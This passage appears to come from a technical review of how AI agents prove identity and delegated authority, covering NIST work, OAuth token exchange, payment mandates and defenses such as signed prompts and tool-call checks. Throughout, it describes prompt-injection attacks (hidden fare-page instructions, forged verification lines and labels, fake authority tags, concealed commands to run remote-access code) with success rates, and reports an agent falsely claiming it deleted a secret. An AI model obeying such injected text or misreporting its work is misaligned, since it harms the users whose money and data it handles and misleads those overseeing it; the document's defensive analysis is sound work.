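Ramil and colleagues propose another approach, which ties collateral to an agent's actions so that misconduct costs its owner money. Inside a company, neither measure is usually necessary because an administrator decides which agents get a certificate. Sybil attacks are mainly a problem for open systems such as Moltbook, where anyone can join.

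### Standards and use in late 2026

Lin and colleagues credit Chan and colleagues' 2024 work with helping to lay the foundations for agent identity by building identity markers into existing infrastructure. By late 2026 standards bodies had taken up the subject but had not agreed on one system. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents came up repeatedly at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, in the groups on OAuth and on workload identity and in an exploratory session on tracing delegation between agents. Flanagan thinks much of the discussion concerned old problems that agents make faster and larger.

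In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a project on agent identity at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked what information an agent's identity needs, whether the identity should be fixed or change with each task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organizations. They listed SPIFFE and OAuth among the standards the project might use.

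Booth and colleagues limited the first phase to agents inside businesses. This was a sensible place to start, since a business can control its own agents, but it left out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the hardest to identify.

In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo says the center received around 650 emails in response, most with dozens of pages attached. It has since decided to cover consumer uses too. More commenters wanted to adapt existing standards than replace them. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description, puts the number of responses at over 600. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US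 agencies now have to use instead of "AI".

NIST's August blog post *Back to the Future* explains why consumer agents are harder to identify. People often give an agent their own password, and a business that receives the login may be unable to tell the agent from the person. Work on credentials that would tie an agent to its user is at an early stage.

In October NIST followed this with ten principles, published in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles.

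Otsuka and colleagues report that Singapore's cybersecurity agency advises organizations to keep a registry of trusted agents and to authenticate them with verifiable credentials. China keeps an official record of each registered AI service that is open to the public. The record identifies the service and its provider, but not individual instances.

Evidence on how widely shared API keys are used is limited. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organizations use them, but this closely matches a result from Gravitee, a company that sells API management software, and may come from the same research. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* reports that Gravitee surveyed more than 1,600 technical leaders and found that 46% still authenticate agents with shared keys. It does not explain how Gravitee chose them. The figure is based on answers from organizations, so it doesn't measure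 the share of agents that use shared keys or show whether those agents handle payments or only summarize meetings.

According to the same article, DataDome, which sells protection against bots, found that about 80% of the sites it tested let in agents with spoofed identities. The article doesn't give the number of sites or describe the test. A site that lets anyone read its public pages would presumably admit a spoofed agent whatever name it used. Measuring the effect of spoofing would require comparing the spoofed agents with the same software under no recognized name, and checking whether the spoofed agents gained access to anything valuable.

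Sharif's own survey covered more than 1,900 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. It found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or replay protection. A count of servers doesn't show how many people use each one, and Sharif is also promoting a security add-on for the protocol. All three figures come from parties with something to sell or promote, but they all indicate that weak identification is common. NIST describes the same habits without giving numbers.

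### Privacy, central control and small operators

An agent's identifier can also identify its owner. If Alice's agent shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bank and a newspaper, the three could combine their records about her. Sharif's sample passport makes this easy because it includes the owner's email address. Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents, and what identifying them implies for the people they act for.

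Supporters of verifiable credentials reply that an agent can prove one fact and hide the rest. For example, Alice's agent could prove that a trusted company has verified its owner without revealing her name or letting sites connect her visits. Indicio, which sells such credentials, gives the example of an agent that proves it is allowed to spend the price of a purchase without disclosing its full budget.

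The cryptography can do this, but a shop that profits from knowing its customers may insist on more information. Privacy also makes Sybil attacks harder to detect, because a site that can't link Alice's visits may be unable to tell whether five agents belong to five people or all to her. Xu and colleagues leave privacy to future work and acknowledge that repeated checks could expose an agent's patterns of activity. Sites can protect privacy more simply by asking for less information. A newspaper, for example, doesn't need to know who owns an agent that reads a free article.

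Central control worries people because whoever issues identities can also refuse or revoke them. Ramil and colleagues add that a central registrar poorly suits agents that are copied and retired at machine speed, across platforms that do not trust one another. The lack of a registrar that everyone trusts is a better objection than speed, which seems a weak one because SPIRE already issues short-lived certificates automatically.

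One answer is to allow many issuers. Sharif's draft lets agents issue their own passports, and also lets companies, federations of organizations and public services issue them. Decentralized identifiers go further by letting an operator keep its name without any issuer's permission. But the receiver still chooses which issuers to trust. If most websites adopted the same list of trusted issuers, whoever wrote that list would have much of the power of a central registrar.

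Small operators could lose out in either system. Otsuka and colleagues mention the risk of a "two-tiered web" in their assessment of the OpenID Foundation's proposals for agents. A site might admit agents from a few large providers and block all others. A hobbyist who signs every request correctly would still be blocked if the site didn't recognize the name.

An agent's identity can be cheap to create. Key pairs are free to generate, and AgentDID registration would cost less than a dollar. Sharif recalls that encrypted web connections became nearly universal after browsers and cloud providers enforced them and certificate issuers began giving certificates away. However, a price low enough for a hobbyist could also let an attacker afford a thousand identities.

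Sites can ease this conflict by giving unfamiliar agents small permissions and adding more after good conduct. Sharif's draft similarly gives self-issued passports the lowest trust level and treats new identities more cautiously than established ones. This approach would probably be enough for reading pages or asking for a quote. A new agent would still need a deposit, or someone the receiver already trusts to vouch for it, to order a payment on its first day.

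## How an agent shows on whose behalf it acts

Agent B can check that an order to pay an invoice came from agent A, but it also needs to know whether agent A may order payments of that size, and on whose behalf. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) defines authentication as confirming an entity's identity, and authorization as determining what that identity may do.

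An agent has only the authority that a person or company gives it. The crudest way to let an agent spend money is to paste a credit card number into its context and tell it to keep to a budget. As South and colleagues point out, the agent will then keep to the budget only if the model behaves as expected and resists prompt injection. They would rather have a booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit. To do that, the service needs to know who set the limit and which agent it applies to.

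### Acting as the user and acting for the user

OAuth lets people give a program limited access to their accounts, for example when a calendar service reads someone's itinerary from an airline. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single grant of this kind well. But it assumes that the user is there to consent, and agents often act hours later or call on other agents. Developers who apply OAuth to agents unchanged tend to let the agent reuse the user's token or give it a broad API key.

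Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, an IETF standard, define a procedure called token exchange. A program sends a token to an authorization server, which is the service that issues tokens, and gets back a different token for use elsewhere. The new token can take one of two forms:

- Under impersonation, the token names only the user, and the receiver can't tell the agent from the user. The authorization server has permitted this, which the fake Chris could not have claimed, but the receiver's records look as if the user had acted in person.
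- Under delegation, the token names the user as its subject and the agent as its actor. The receiver knows that the agent is acting and whom it represents.

Delegation is the better choice for agents. If an airline gets a strange booking through an impersonation token, it can do little except block the traveler's account. With a delegation token, it can block the agent or set lower limits for agents than for people.

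### A flight for up to $400

Suppose a traveler in Los Angeles authorizes her assistant to spend up to $400 on a flight to Chicago on 14 November. The assistant hires a booking agent, which buys the ticket from an airline. With token exchange, the chain could work like this:

1. The traveler logs in to an authorization server and approves the grant. The server signs a first token and gives it to the assistant.
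2. The assistant sends this token back to the server, together with a token that identifies the booking agent. It asks for a new token with a limit of $350, because it wants to keep $50 for a checked bag.
3. The server verifies both tokens, decides whether the booking agent may act for the traveler, and signs a second token.
4. The booking agent presents the second token to the airline.

| Field | First token | Second token |
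|---|---|---|
| Subject | Traveler | Traveler |
| Actor | Assistant | Booking agent |
| Earlier actor | None | Assistant |
| Intended receiver | Authorization server | Airline |
| Permitted purchase | One flight, Los Angeles to Chicago, 14 November | The same |
| Spending limit | $400 | $350 |
| Expires | In 24 hours | In one hour |

The airline checks that a server it trusts signed the token, and that the token names the airline as its recipient and has not expired. It also asks the booking agent to prove that it holds the key tied to the token, as in DPoP. Then the airline compares the purchase with the grant, accepting a $340 ticket to Chicago on the right day but rejecting one for $360. Jones and colleagues leave the wording of permissions to each service, so the airline and the server would first have to agree on how to write the route, the date and the price limit.

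Each token in such a chain may grant no more authority than the one before it, a rule Otsuka and colleagues call scope attenuation. A token cannot have a higher spending limit than the previous one, expire later, or allow purchases that the previous one does not. Without this rule, an assistant with $400 to spend could authorize a booking agent to spend $4,000.

The airline can't check the rule because it never sees the first token. The second token does name the assistant, but Jones and colleagues tell receivers to treat earlier actors as "informational only" and to base decisions on the current actor and the token's main fields. They don't require the authorization server to narrow the token's permissions, though they suggest limited permissions and short lifetimes as protection against abuse. The traveler therefore depends on the server to refuse a request for $4,000.

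If the user changes her mind, revoking the old token does not automatically revoke the new one, because token exchange creates no lasting link between them. Unless the server's developers have added a way to revoke both together, the booking agent can still buy the ticket until its one-hour token expires.

Even a server that enforces narrowing may fail to protect the overall limit. If the assistant hires two booking agents and gives each of them $400, both grants satisfy the rule, but the traveler could pay $800. Somebody has to keep a running total, as with the hundred copies of agent A that each tracked their own limit. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that reserves each amount against the overall limit before issuing a single-use credential for the purchase.

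### Chains of three or more hops

If the booking agent passes the job to a ticket wholesaler's agent, the chain has three grants, and each of the three agents may belong to a different company with its own authorization server. The airline may never have dealt with the server that signed the traveler's original grant.

Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that would let every service along such a chain trace the authority back to the traveler. They say this is because no widely deployed token format carries a chain of grants that the receiver can verify cryptographically, and because services have no shared vocabulary for permissions, so they can't compare one grant with the next. If one company writes "travel.book" and another writes "flights:purchase", the airline's software can't tell whether the second permission is narrower than the first.

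McGuinness (2026) notes that even the OAuth standards, which supply useful parts such as the actor field, have no consistent way to represent delegation across different kinds of token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual draft that McGuinness submitted to the IETF in April, proposes one.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes that the user sign a grant of authority to a coordinating agent, which then signs narrower grants to other agents. Each grant names the identity of the agent that may use it. The service receives the whole chain of grants, verifies every signature, and refuses the request if any grant gives more authority than the one before it.

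In one example, a user gives a coordinator called Atlas a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris for two. Atlas gives a flight agent a budget of $1,500 and permission to hold seats, but not to pay for them. Other agents hold hotel rooms and restaurant tables. Once the user has approved the whole plan, Atlas revokes these grants and signs new ones that permit payment and set more exact amounts. The user can stop everything by revoking the grant to Atlas, because a service that follows the chain of grants will find the revocation and refuse the request.

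This only works if the service checks online for revocations. Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that a token that a service can verify entirely offline is very hard to revoke, and they consider the delay from checking online acceptable in most cases. They also acknowledge that what counts as narrower differs between domains, so their chain would supply the missing format but not the missing vocabulary. Software can easily compare amounts of money, but would have much more trouble deciding whether "a quiet hotel near the Louvre" falls within "reasonable accommodation in Paris".

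### Delegation tokens signed by the user

In token exchange, the authorization server signs the tokens, and the airline has to accept the server's word that the traveler agreed. South and colleagues would have the traveler sign the grant herself. Their design adds two tokens to OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth that many websites use for logins:

- The ID token describes the user. The identity provider, which is the service that handles the login, signs it. This token exists already.
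- The agent-ID token describes the agent, which the user has registered with the same provider. It can list the agent's abilities and limitations, and the agent's owner controls the keys behind it.
- The delegation token authorizes the agent to act. The user signs it. It contains references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes, along with the limits of the grant and an expiry time or a way to revoke it.

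The traveler's signature covers the person, the agent and the permission together, so the booking agent could not attach her $400 grant to a different agent's description.

She would also have to put "up to $400 on a flight to Chicago" into a form that ordinary software can enforce. South and colleagues consider plain language too ambiguous to be the only safeguard. They propose that a language model translate the user's sentence into formal rules, which the user then reviews. Even a tricked agent could not exceed those rules. They leave the reliability of the translation to future work, but it matters because a user who can't read the rules well enough to spot a mistake will approve it. South and colleagues also warn that people who receive too many requests for approval start granting them without looking.

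### Payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signed delegation to shopping. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* describes the original version, in which users signed an "intent" mandate and a "cart" mandate. Version 0.2 has a Checkout Mandate, which shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which shows the companies handling the payment what it may pay.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, if the user is present, the merchant first signs the checkout, including its items and price. The user then reviews it on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software with no language model, and signs both mandates. Each mandate contains a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, which fixes the items and price.

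If the user will be away, she signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain her conditions and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own private key and presents them along with the open ones. The merchant verifies both signatures and checks the purchase against every condition. It must refuse the purchase if it does not recognize a condition. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

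AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to sign a user's mandate. In the first, an outside issuer has given the user a signed credential, and her trusted surface signs the mandate with the matching key. In the second, the company that provides the agent shows her the mandate, obtains her consent and signs with its own key. Merchants then have only the company's word that she agreed, and the company must ensure that the agent can't use the key.

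AP2 could enforce parts of the $400 grant. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes conditions for a price range, a total budget, permitted merchants and acceptable items. But acceptable items are identified by product number, which a traveler can't provide before choosing a flight. Enforcing the route and date would need either a new type of condition, which AP2 lets developers define, or the traveler's approval of the finished checkout. The merchant can also require that approval if a request doesn't name a specific product.

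The protocol doesn't yet cover the step from the assistant to the booking agent. Its designers consider such delegation possible but left it out of version 0.2. The protocol also relies on the agent to obey the rule against presenting an open mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected. An agent under an attacker's influence could ignore this rule and send the same mandate to two airlines at once. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds single-use enforcement to AP2 to deal with such replays.

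In April 2026 Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards such as passkeys. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Mastercard contributed a related framework called Verifiable Intent, and that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments working group. Support from the card networks should help adoption, though The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that version 0.2 of AP2 is still a pre-release.

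### Credentials that prove a human is behind an agent

Some websites need to know only that an agent represents a real person, not which person. A personhood credential is a statement that its holder is a real person, signed by an issuer that has checked this. It need not reveal the holder's name. The holder then signs a delegation to the agent. The issuer's signature covers only the claim about the holder, not the agent or its actions.

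South and colleagues suggest combining the two. Their example is Australia's social media ban, under which platforms may ask users to prove their age with an identity document or a face scan. An agent can't complete a face scan, so the check may lock out agents that work for adults. A platform could admit agents whose delegation traces back to a verified person. It could then let such an agent look up a user's friends to help draft an email.

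Such a credential makes Sybil attacks harder, but one verified person can still authorize a thousand agents, and people can lend or sell their credentials. The credential would add little for the flight to Chicago, because the airline needs a passenger's name and a payment anyway.

### The confused deputy

Suppose every signature in the traveler's chain is valid and the booking agent opens a fare-comparison page. An attacker has hidden an instruction on the page to book the ticket in his own name. The booking agent obeys and presents its token, and the airline sees a properly authorized agent buying a $340 ticket to Chicago.

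A program in this position is called a confused deputy. It holds authority from one party, and another gets it to use that authority for their own ends. The attacker doesn't have to steal a key or forge a token. Otsuka and colleagues note that OAuth can confirm that a token is valid and covers the request, but can't prevent this misuse.

They find the risk especially high with the Model Context Protocol. An agent that logs in to a server gains access to every tool the server offers, and its calls include no verifiable reference to the user request that justified them. If the server offers both a fare search and a payment tool, the server cannot determine whether a payment request came from the traveler or a web page.

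A narrower grant reduces what the attacker can gain. The table compares a grant for "a flight, up to $400" with one that also fixes the passenger, route and date. The comparison assumes that the airline enforces every limit.

| What the hidden text tells the booking agent to do | "A flight, up to $400" | Passenger, route and date also fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a $900 ticket | Prevented | Prevented |
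| Buy a $400 gift card | Prevented | Prevented |
| Buy a ticket in the attacker's name | Allowed | Prevented |
| Buy the traveler a ticket for the wrong day | Allowed | Prevented |
| Buy a $390 ticket when a similar one costs $210 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send the traveler's date of birth to the attacker | Not covered | Not covered |

The overpriced ticket gets through because it fits what the traveler authorized. An airline or a travel site could profit from hidden text that steers agents towards expensive fares, and every such sale would fall within the token's limits. She could lower the limit to $250, but then the agent couldn't buy a ticket on days when all the fares are higher. A rule such as "the cheapest suitable flight" would come closer to what she wants, but the airline can't enforce it because it doesn't know its competitors' fares and has no reason to send her to a competitor.

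The user could also insist on approving the final purchase. She would probably notice a stranger's name on the ticket, but she would have to repeat the agent's search to notice that the fare was too high. Approving the grant in advance has a similar weakness. In AP2, the shopping agent drafts the mandate that the user signs. If the agent has already read hostile text, the mandate's conditions may favor the attacker, and the only check left is the user reading them on the screen.

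The traveler's date of birth needs separate protection. Subramanian and Sengupta would keep private keys and signed credentials in a wallet outside the model's context, so that hidden text can't get the model to reveal them. But the booking agent still needs the traveler's personal details to fill in the airline's form. A spending limit doesn't control where else the agent sends them, so her grant would also have to restrict which sites may receive her data, and the harness would have to block all others.

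## How a language model is told that a message has been verified

An agent's harness can check the signature on a payment order and get a definite answer, but the model can't. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (2023), an early proposal to sign messages between users and models, notes that a language model can neither sign nor verify, and gives both jobs to separate software. But only part of the check in that design is exact, because a language model still has to judge whether the application in between has changed the meaning of the user's signed request.

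After the harness checks a signature, it has to pass the result to the model. It usually does this by adding a line of text to the model's input, but an attacker can write the same line.

Suppose an attacker sends agent B an unsigned email. The attacker writes "Signature of agent A verified" on the first line, then instructs B to pay invoice 4418, for €9,800, into the attacker's account. B's operator could handle such messages in three ways.

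### One forged order in three designs

In the simplest design, the harness discards every message that lacks a valid signature. The forged order never reaches the model, however convincing it is. But B would also miss a genuine email from a supplier who has spotted a mistake in an invoice, unless the supplier signs its emails and B's harness has stored the key needed to verify them.

In the second design, the harness gives the model everything and labels each passage with its source. An attacker can still write, in an email labeled "outside email, not verified", that the harness has verified the signature, and the model may treat that claim as true. The attacker can also try to forge a label by writing the marker that ends the harness's label, followed by a new label that names agent A. Software can prevent this forgery, for example by deleting anything in the email that looks like a label,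 but it can't ensure that the model follows a correct label.

In the third design, the developer trains the model on labeled examples until it usually ignores instructions from untrusted sources. The forged order still reaches the model but is less likely to work. How much less likely depends on the attacker's wording, which the operator can't know in advance.

### Secret words and secret tags

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) tested marking authorized users' commands with a secret word, without using cryptography. GPT-4 replaced "delete" in a user's command with a nonsense word. A second model was supposed to issue the real deletion command only if the command contained that word, and to return an error if an attacker sent a plain "delete".

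None of the attackers' requests succeeded. When the second model was GPT-4 with suitable instructions, it handled every genuine command correctly. A smaller model that Suo trained for the task handled between 73% and 100%, depending on how users phrased the command.

The attackers in this test did not know the secret word. Anyone who saw it once could use it to delete any file, so the word has the same weakness as an API key.

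*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes the secret harder to reuse by generating new tags for every request. One tag marks the user's instruction and another marks the outside text. The model is told to answer every instruction, but to put its answer to the user inside an "authorized" tag and any other answers inside an "unauthorized" one. Software then keeps only the authorized answer. If agent B worked this way, its model could respond to the forged order without causing a payment, as long as it put the response inside the "unauthorized" tag.

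Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the whole design except the current tags. These attackers made up their own tags and told the model to put its answer to their instructions in the authorized section. They never succeeded against GPT-3.5, but succeeded in 26% to 34% of attempts against a small Llama 3 model, compared with 60% to 98% when it had no defense. On a second set of 510 harmful tool requests, they failed against both models.

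When Wang and colleagues kept the secret tags but removed the instructions for sorting the answers, attackers still succeeded against GPT-3.5 in 34% to 56% of attempts. The tags prevent an attacker from copying a label, but the model has to sort its answers correctly. The full defense also made the answers worse. On a scale of 1 to 10, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, the average score fell from 7.9 to 6.9 for GPT-3.5 and from 8.3 to 6.7 for Llama 3.

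### Signed labels

*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) combines labels with cryptographic signatures. Software labels each passage of a prompt with its type, source, timestamp and trust rating, then signs the passage and label together. A gateway verifies every signature before the prompt goes to the model, and rejects the whole prompt if any signature fails. The model does no cryptography itself, but gets written instructions to treat any passage rated "untrusted" as data and never to follow orders in it.

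A valid signature in this system shows that the label is genuine, but the passage may still be hostile. B's software would sign the attacker's email along with its "untrusted" rating, and the gateway would let both through.

Peh had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate restaurant reviews from 1 to 5. Half of the reviews contained a fake system note that demanded a rating of 100. Without the fences, 260 of 300 attacks succeeded, and with them none did. In one separate test, the gateway rejected a forged label because its signature was invalid. Signing and checking added about 2 milliseconds per request.

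The drop from 260 to zero is weak evidence for signatures, because those 300 attacks did not involve forged labels. The fenced prompts also contained labels and a written warning, and either could explain the result. A better test would have included prompts with the same labels and warning but no signatures. Signed labels seem most useful when a passage goes through databases or other programs on its way to the model, and less useful when a harness fetches an email and labels it immediately, since the email's source is already established.

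Peh calls the experiment a proof of concept and notes that it covered only two types of attack. The attackers also did not adapt to the defense. Rejecting the whole prompt when one signature fails lets an attacker block the agent's work, since a forged label in one email would keep the model from reading anything else in the prompt. The harness could avoid this by replacing the characters that form a label with harmless equivalents whenever they appear in outside text.

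### Origin tags and trained models

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) describe an attack in which an agent obeys instructions in a document and copies them into its message to the next agent. As a defense, they tested labeling agents' messages so that the receiver could tell them from the user's.

The tags did little by themselves. This isn't surprising, because agents in a team have to act on each other's messages, so learning that another agent wrote a message gives the receiver no reason to ignore it. The tags stopped every attack when combined with marking, which places a special symbol between the words of untrusted text, and let 3% of attacks through when combined with a written warning. The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

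*StruQ* (2024) follows the third design. It splits a request into an instruction, such as "Is this email trying to sell something?", and data, such as the email. The developer trains the model to follow only the instruction, and software removes any text in the data that imitates the separators between the two parts.

According to the survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against Llama and Mistral models with this training. Attacks found by a program that used the model's internal calculations to guide its search succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%. An attacker can't run this search directly on a model whose weights are secret, but the gap between 2% and 58% shows how misleading a test can be if its attackers don't adapt to the defense.

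Role spoofing by Edelman and colleagues (2026) worked on every model they tested. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) cites a finding that adaptive attacks get past filters more than 85% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about labels, because filters are meant to detect hostile text, while labels indicate where text came from. The paper argues for defenses that an attacker cannot reach by manipulating the prompt.

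### The fake authority tags

Models sometimes resist fake authority tags without help. In the Discord study, one agent rejected more than 14 variations of tags that a researcher named Sam had meant as signs that the agent's safety filters were off. The agent replied that they were just "words in angle brackets". It also refused to follow instructions that Sam had hidden in an image and in encoded text.

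However, the agent may have refused because of what Sam wanted. He asked, among other things, for instructions on hot-wiring a car, which a model might refuse to give anyone. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the agent responded to the content of the requests and not to their formatting or claimed authority. Judging requests by their content would not protect agent B, because paying invoices is an ordinary task for it. If the attacker's email looks like any other order, the false claim of verification is the main thing B's model has to detect.

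Fourteen refusals are also too few to show that an attack can't succeed. If each attempt had an independent 19% chance of success, all 14 would still fail about one time in 20. A signature check outside the model gives the same result no matter how many times the attempt is repeated.

### Checking what the agent does

The harness can also run a check after the model has read a message, when the model calls a tool. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) places checks outside the model on prompts, tool calls, data and the record of the conversation. When an agent calls a tool, the agent's software signs the request. Software at the tool verifies the signature and then checks the request against the organization's rules.

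In one example, hidden text in a financial document gets the model to request a file of passwords. The request has a valid signature because it came from the agent. The tool still rejects it because a rule forbids access to files with "credential" in their names.

The outcome for the forged invoice therefore depends on the payment rule. If B may pay any invoice up to €10,000, the attacker gets the €9,800. But the harness could require every payment to match an order signed by agent A, with the same invoice number, amount and account. The payment would then fail even if B's model treated the attacker's email as genuine, because no matching order exists.

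Rajagopalan and Rao tested their own system on 174 cases covering 11 kinds of attack. It caught every attack and blocked no legitimate request. The checks took less than a millisecond unless they required a call to another language model. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, a security company.

The perfect score mainly shows that the software enforces the rules it has been given. A company that adopts the system has to write its own rules and will probably overlook some. In Rajagopalan and Rao's design, a missing policy imposes no restriction, so an oversight could let an attack through. The guarantee also holds only if the attacker can't tamper with the checking software.

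### Signed requests to read unsigned material

A signed order often requires an agent to read text that nobody has signed. Agent A might ask B to find out why invoice 4417 is higher than last month's, and to pay it if there is a good reason. B has to read the supplier's emails and perhaps its online price list, so it can't do the job if the harness discards all unsigned text. But if the harness lets the text in, an attacker can hide instructions there, and A's signature on the original order doesn't prevent this.

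One compromise lets the model read unsigned text but limits what that text can change. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) separates a control agent, which proposes each action, from a data agent, which retrieves information. Neither agent can create signatures. A retrieved value must pass checks outside the model before it can fill a sensitive field in a later instruction. Similarly, B's harness could accept a new amount from the supplier's email, up to a limit in A's order, but take the account number only from the company's own records.

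These checks work best for values that software can compare with a record or a limit. The supplier could still invent a reason for the higher price, and B might pay an extra €300 that is within the limit. Summaries and judgments are harder to protect, because software usually has no correct answer to compare them with. In Peh's restaurant test, a simple range check would have caught a rating of 100 on a five-point scale, but not a 5 given because a hidden note asked for it.

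The best design therefore depends on the agent's work. For payments, a company that already issues purchase orders can require a matching signed order at little extra cost. An agent that reports on websites has to read unsigned text, and its report may have no fields that software can check. Its operator has to rely more on labels and training, and should limit what the agent can do with that text.

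## Why a verified sender may still be compromised

Suppose agent A's order to pay invoice 4417 reaches agent B, B's harness verifies the signature, and no attacker interferes with how the model learns the result. It is tempting to reason from there as follows:

1. Agent A's key signed this order.
2. So agent A sent it.
3. So agent A means it.
4. So the company wants the invoice paid, and B should pay it.

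The signature establishes only the first line. Each later line needs a premise that B has to get from somewhere else.

### Said, believes and controls

Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, set out rules for this kind of reasoning. They wanted to find flaws in the protocols that computers use to establish each other's identity. Their logic separates three things that people easily run together:

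- A *said* X if A at some time sent a message that included X.
- A *believes* X if A may act as though X is true.
- A *controls* X if A is an authority on X, so that others should trust A about it.

Three rules lead from a signature to a conclusion. Let X be "the company wants invoice 4417 paid".

- If B believes that K is A's public key, and B sees X signed with the matching private key, then B believes that A said X.
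- If B also believes that X is fresh, meaning that nobody sent it before the current exchange, then B believes that A believes X.
- If B also believes that A controls X, then B believes X.

A message is fresh if any part of it is fresh, so the one-use number in A's order satisfies the freshness premise. B's operator has to supply the other two premises, that the key belongs to A and that A is an authority on the company's payments.

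The freshness rule also assumes that the sender is honest. If A is dishonest, a recent message shows that A said X recently, but not that A believes X. Burrows and colleagues state this assumption and make no attempt to deal with untrustworthy participants. In the 1990 version, they tell anyone who uses the logic to make sure that all participants believe the messages they generate. This was reasonable for protocols in which a trusted server hands out keys, but nobody can use the logic to prove that a sender is honest, because the proof already assumes it.

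*A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication* (Abadi and Tuttle, 1991) dropped the assumption that participants believe what they say, because some protocols require a participant to forward a message it doesn't necessarily believe. Abadi and Tuttle also argued that honesty isn't well defined, since the same protocol can be honest in one environment and not in another. Under their replacement rule, if A controls X and has recently said X, then X is true. The recipient, B, no longer needs to know what A believes, which helps when A runs on a language model.

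The change depends entirely on "A controls X". B can't derive this from A's messages because it is one of B's starting assumptions. If an attacker is steering A, the assumption is false, but every step of the proof is still valid.

B's operator can at least keep the assumption narrow, because authority in this logic always concerns particular statements. Burrows and colleagues give the example of a server that others trust to generate good encryption keys but need not trust about anything else. Similarly, agent A might be an authority on which invoices the company wants to pay, but not on which bank account belongs to a supplier. A's order contains both claims, and the logic allows B to treat them separately. B could accept the first because it came from A and check the second against the company's records.

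A sender can also be wrong when no attacker is involved. In the Discord study, a researcher who had given Ash a secret asked it to delete the related email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it reset its email client instead and lost access to its own mail. Shapira and colleagues report that Ash claimed to have deleted the secret while the data remained recoverable. A signature would have verified that the claim came from Ash, but the claim would still have been false. Otsuka and colleagues add that a model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee how it will behave.

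### Four kinds of compromise

An attacker can break the inference in several places. In each case below, B receives a fraudulent order with a valid signature.

| What has happened | Who signed the order | Who decided its content | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker has hijacked agent A | Agent A | The attacker | A still acts for the company |
| An attacker has stolen A's private key | The attacker | The attacker | Only A uses the key |
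| A's operator is hostile | Agent A | The operator | The operator deserves B's trust |
| A is honest but passes on hostile text | Agent A | An outsider | The words are A's own |

Hidden text can hijack agent A just as it hijacked the booking agent that read a fare-comparison page. A then writes the fraudulent order, and A's harness signs it. The key is A's and the message is recent. A even "believes" the order in Burrows and colleagues' sense, since it acts as though the company wants the invoice paid. But A's authority has failed, because the company gave it on the understanding that A would follow the company's instructions, and A is now following someone else's.

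A hijacked agent may show no sign of it in its ordinary work. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, hid instructions in a document that an agent would retrieve to answer a user's question. The text was white on a white background, in the smallest possible font. It told the agent to decode and run a program that gave the attacker remote access to the computer. With 15 of the 18 models tested, the agent ran the program at least once while still answering the user's question correctly.

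Software companies can also be compromised while their signatures remain valid. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders added a back door to the company's Orion network-monitoring product before SolarWinds signed the update. Customers' computers verified the genuine signature and installed the update, including the back door.

Somebody else may sign in agent A's name with a stolen key while A works normally. Burrows and colleagues require that only a private key's owner and parties the owner trusts know the key. Abadi and Tuttle, writing about shared keys, point out that who uses the key is what matters, and secrecy is only a means to that end. The same reasoning applies to a private key. Malicious software that uses the key on A's own machine would leave it secret, but A would no longer be its only user. A hijacked agent meets both conditions, because its key stays secret and only the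 agent uses it.

The right fix depends on whether the key was stolen or the agent was hijacked. Replacing the key stops a thief, but a hijacked agent would sign its next fraudulent order with the new key.

A hostile operator can misuse its own agent without a break-in. The operator may have set up the agent to defraud B from the start, or may have run it honestly for a year before changing its instructions. A verified name at least tells B whom to complain about, if the name leads to a real company.

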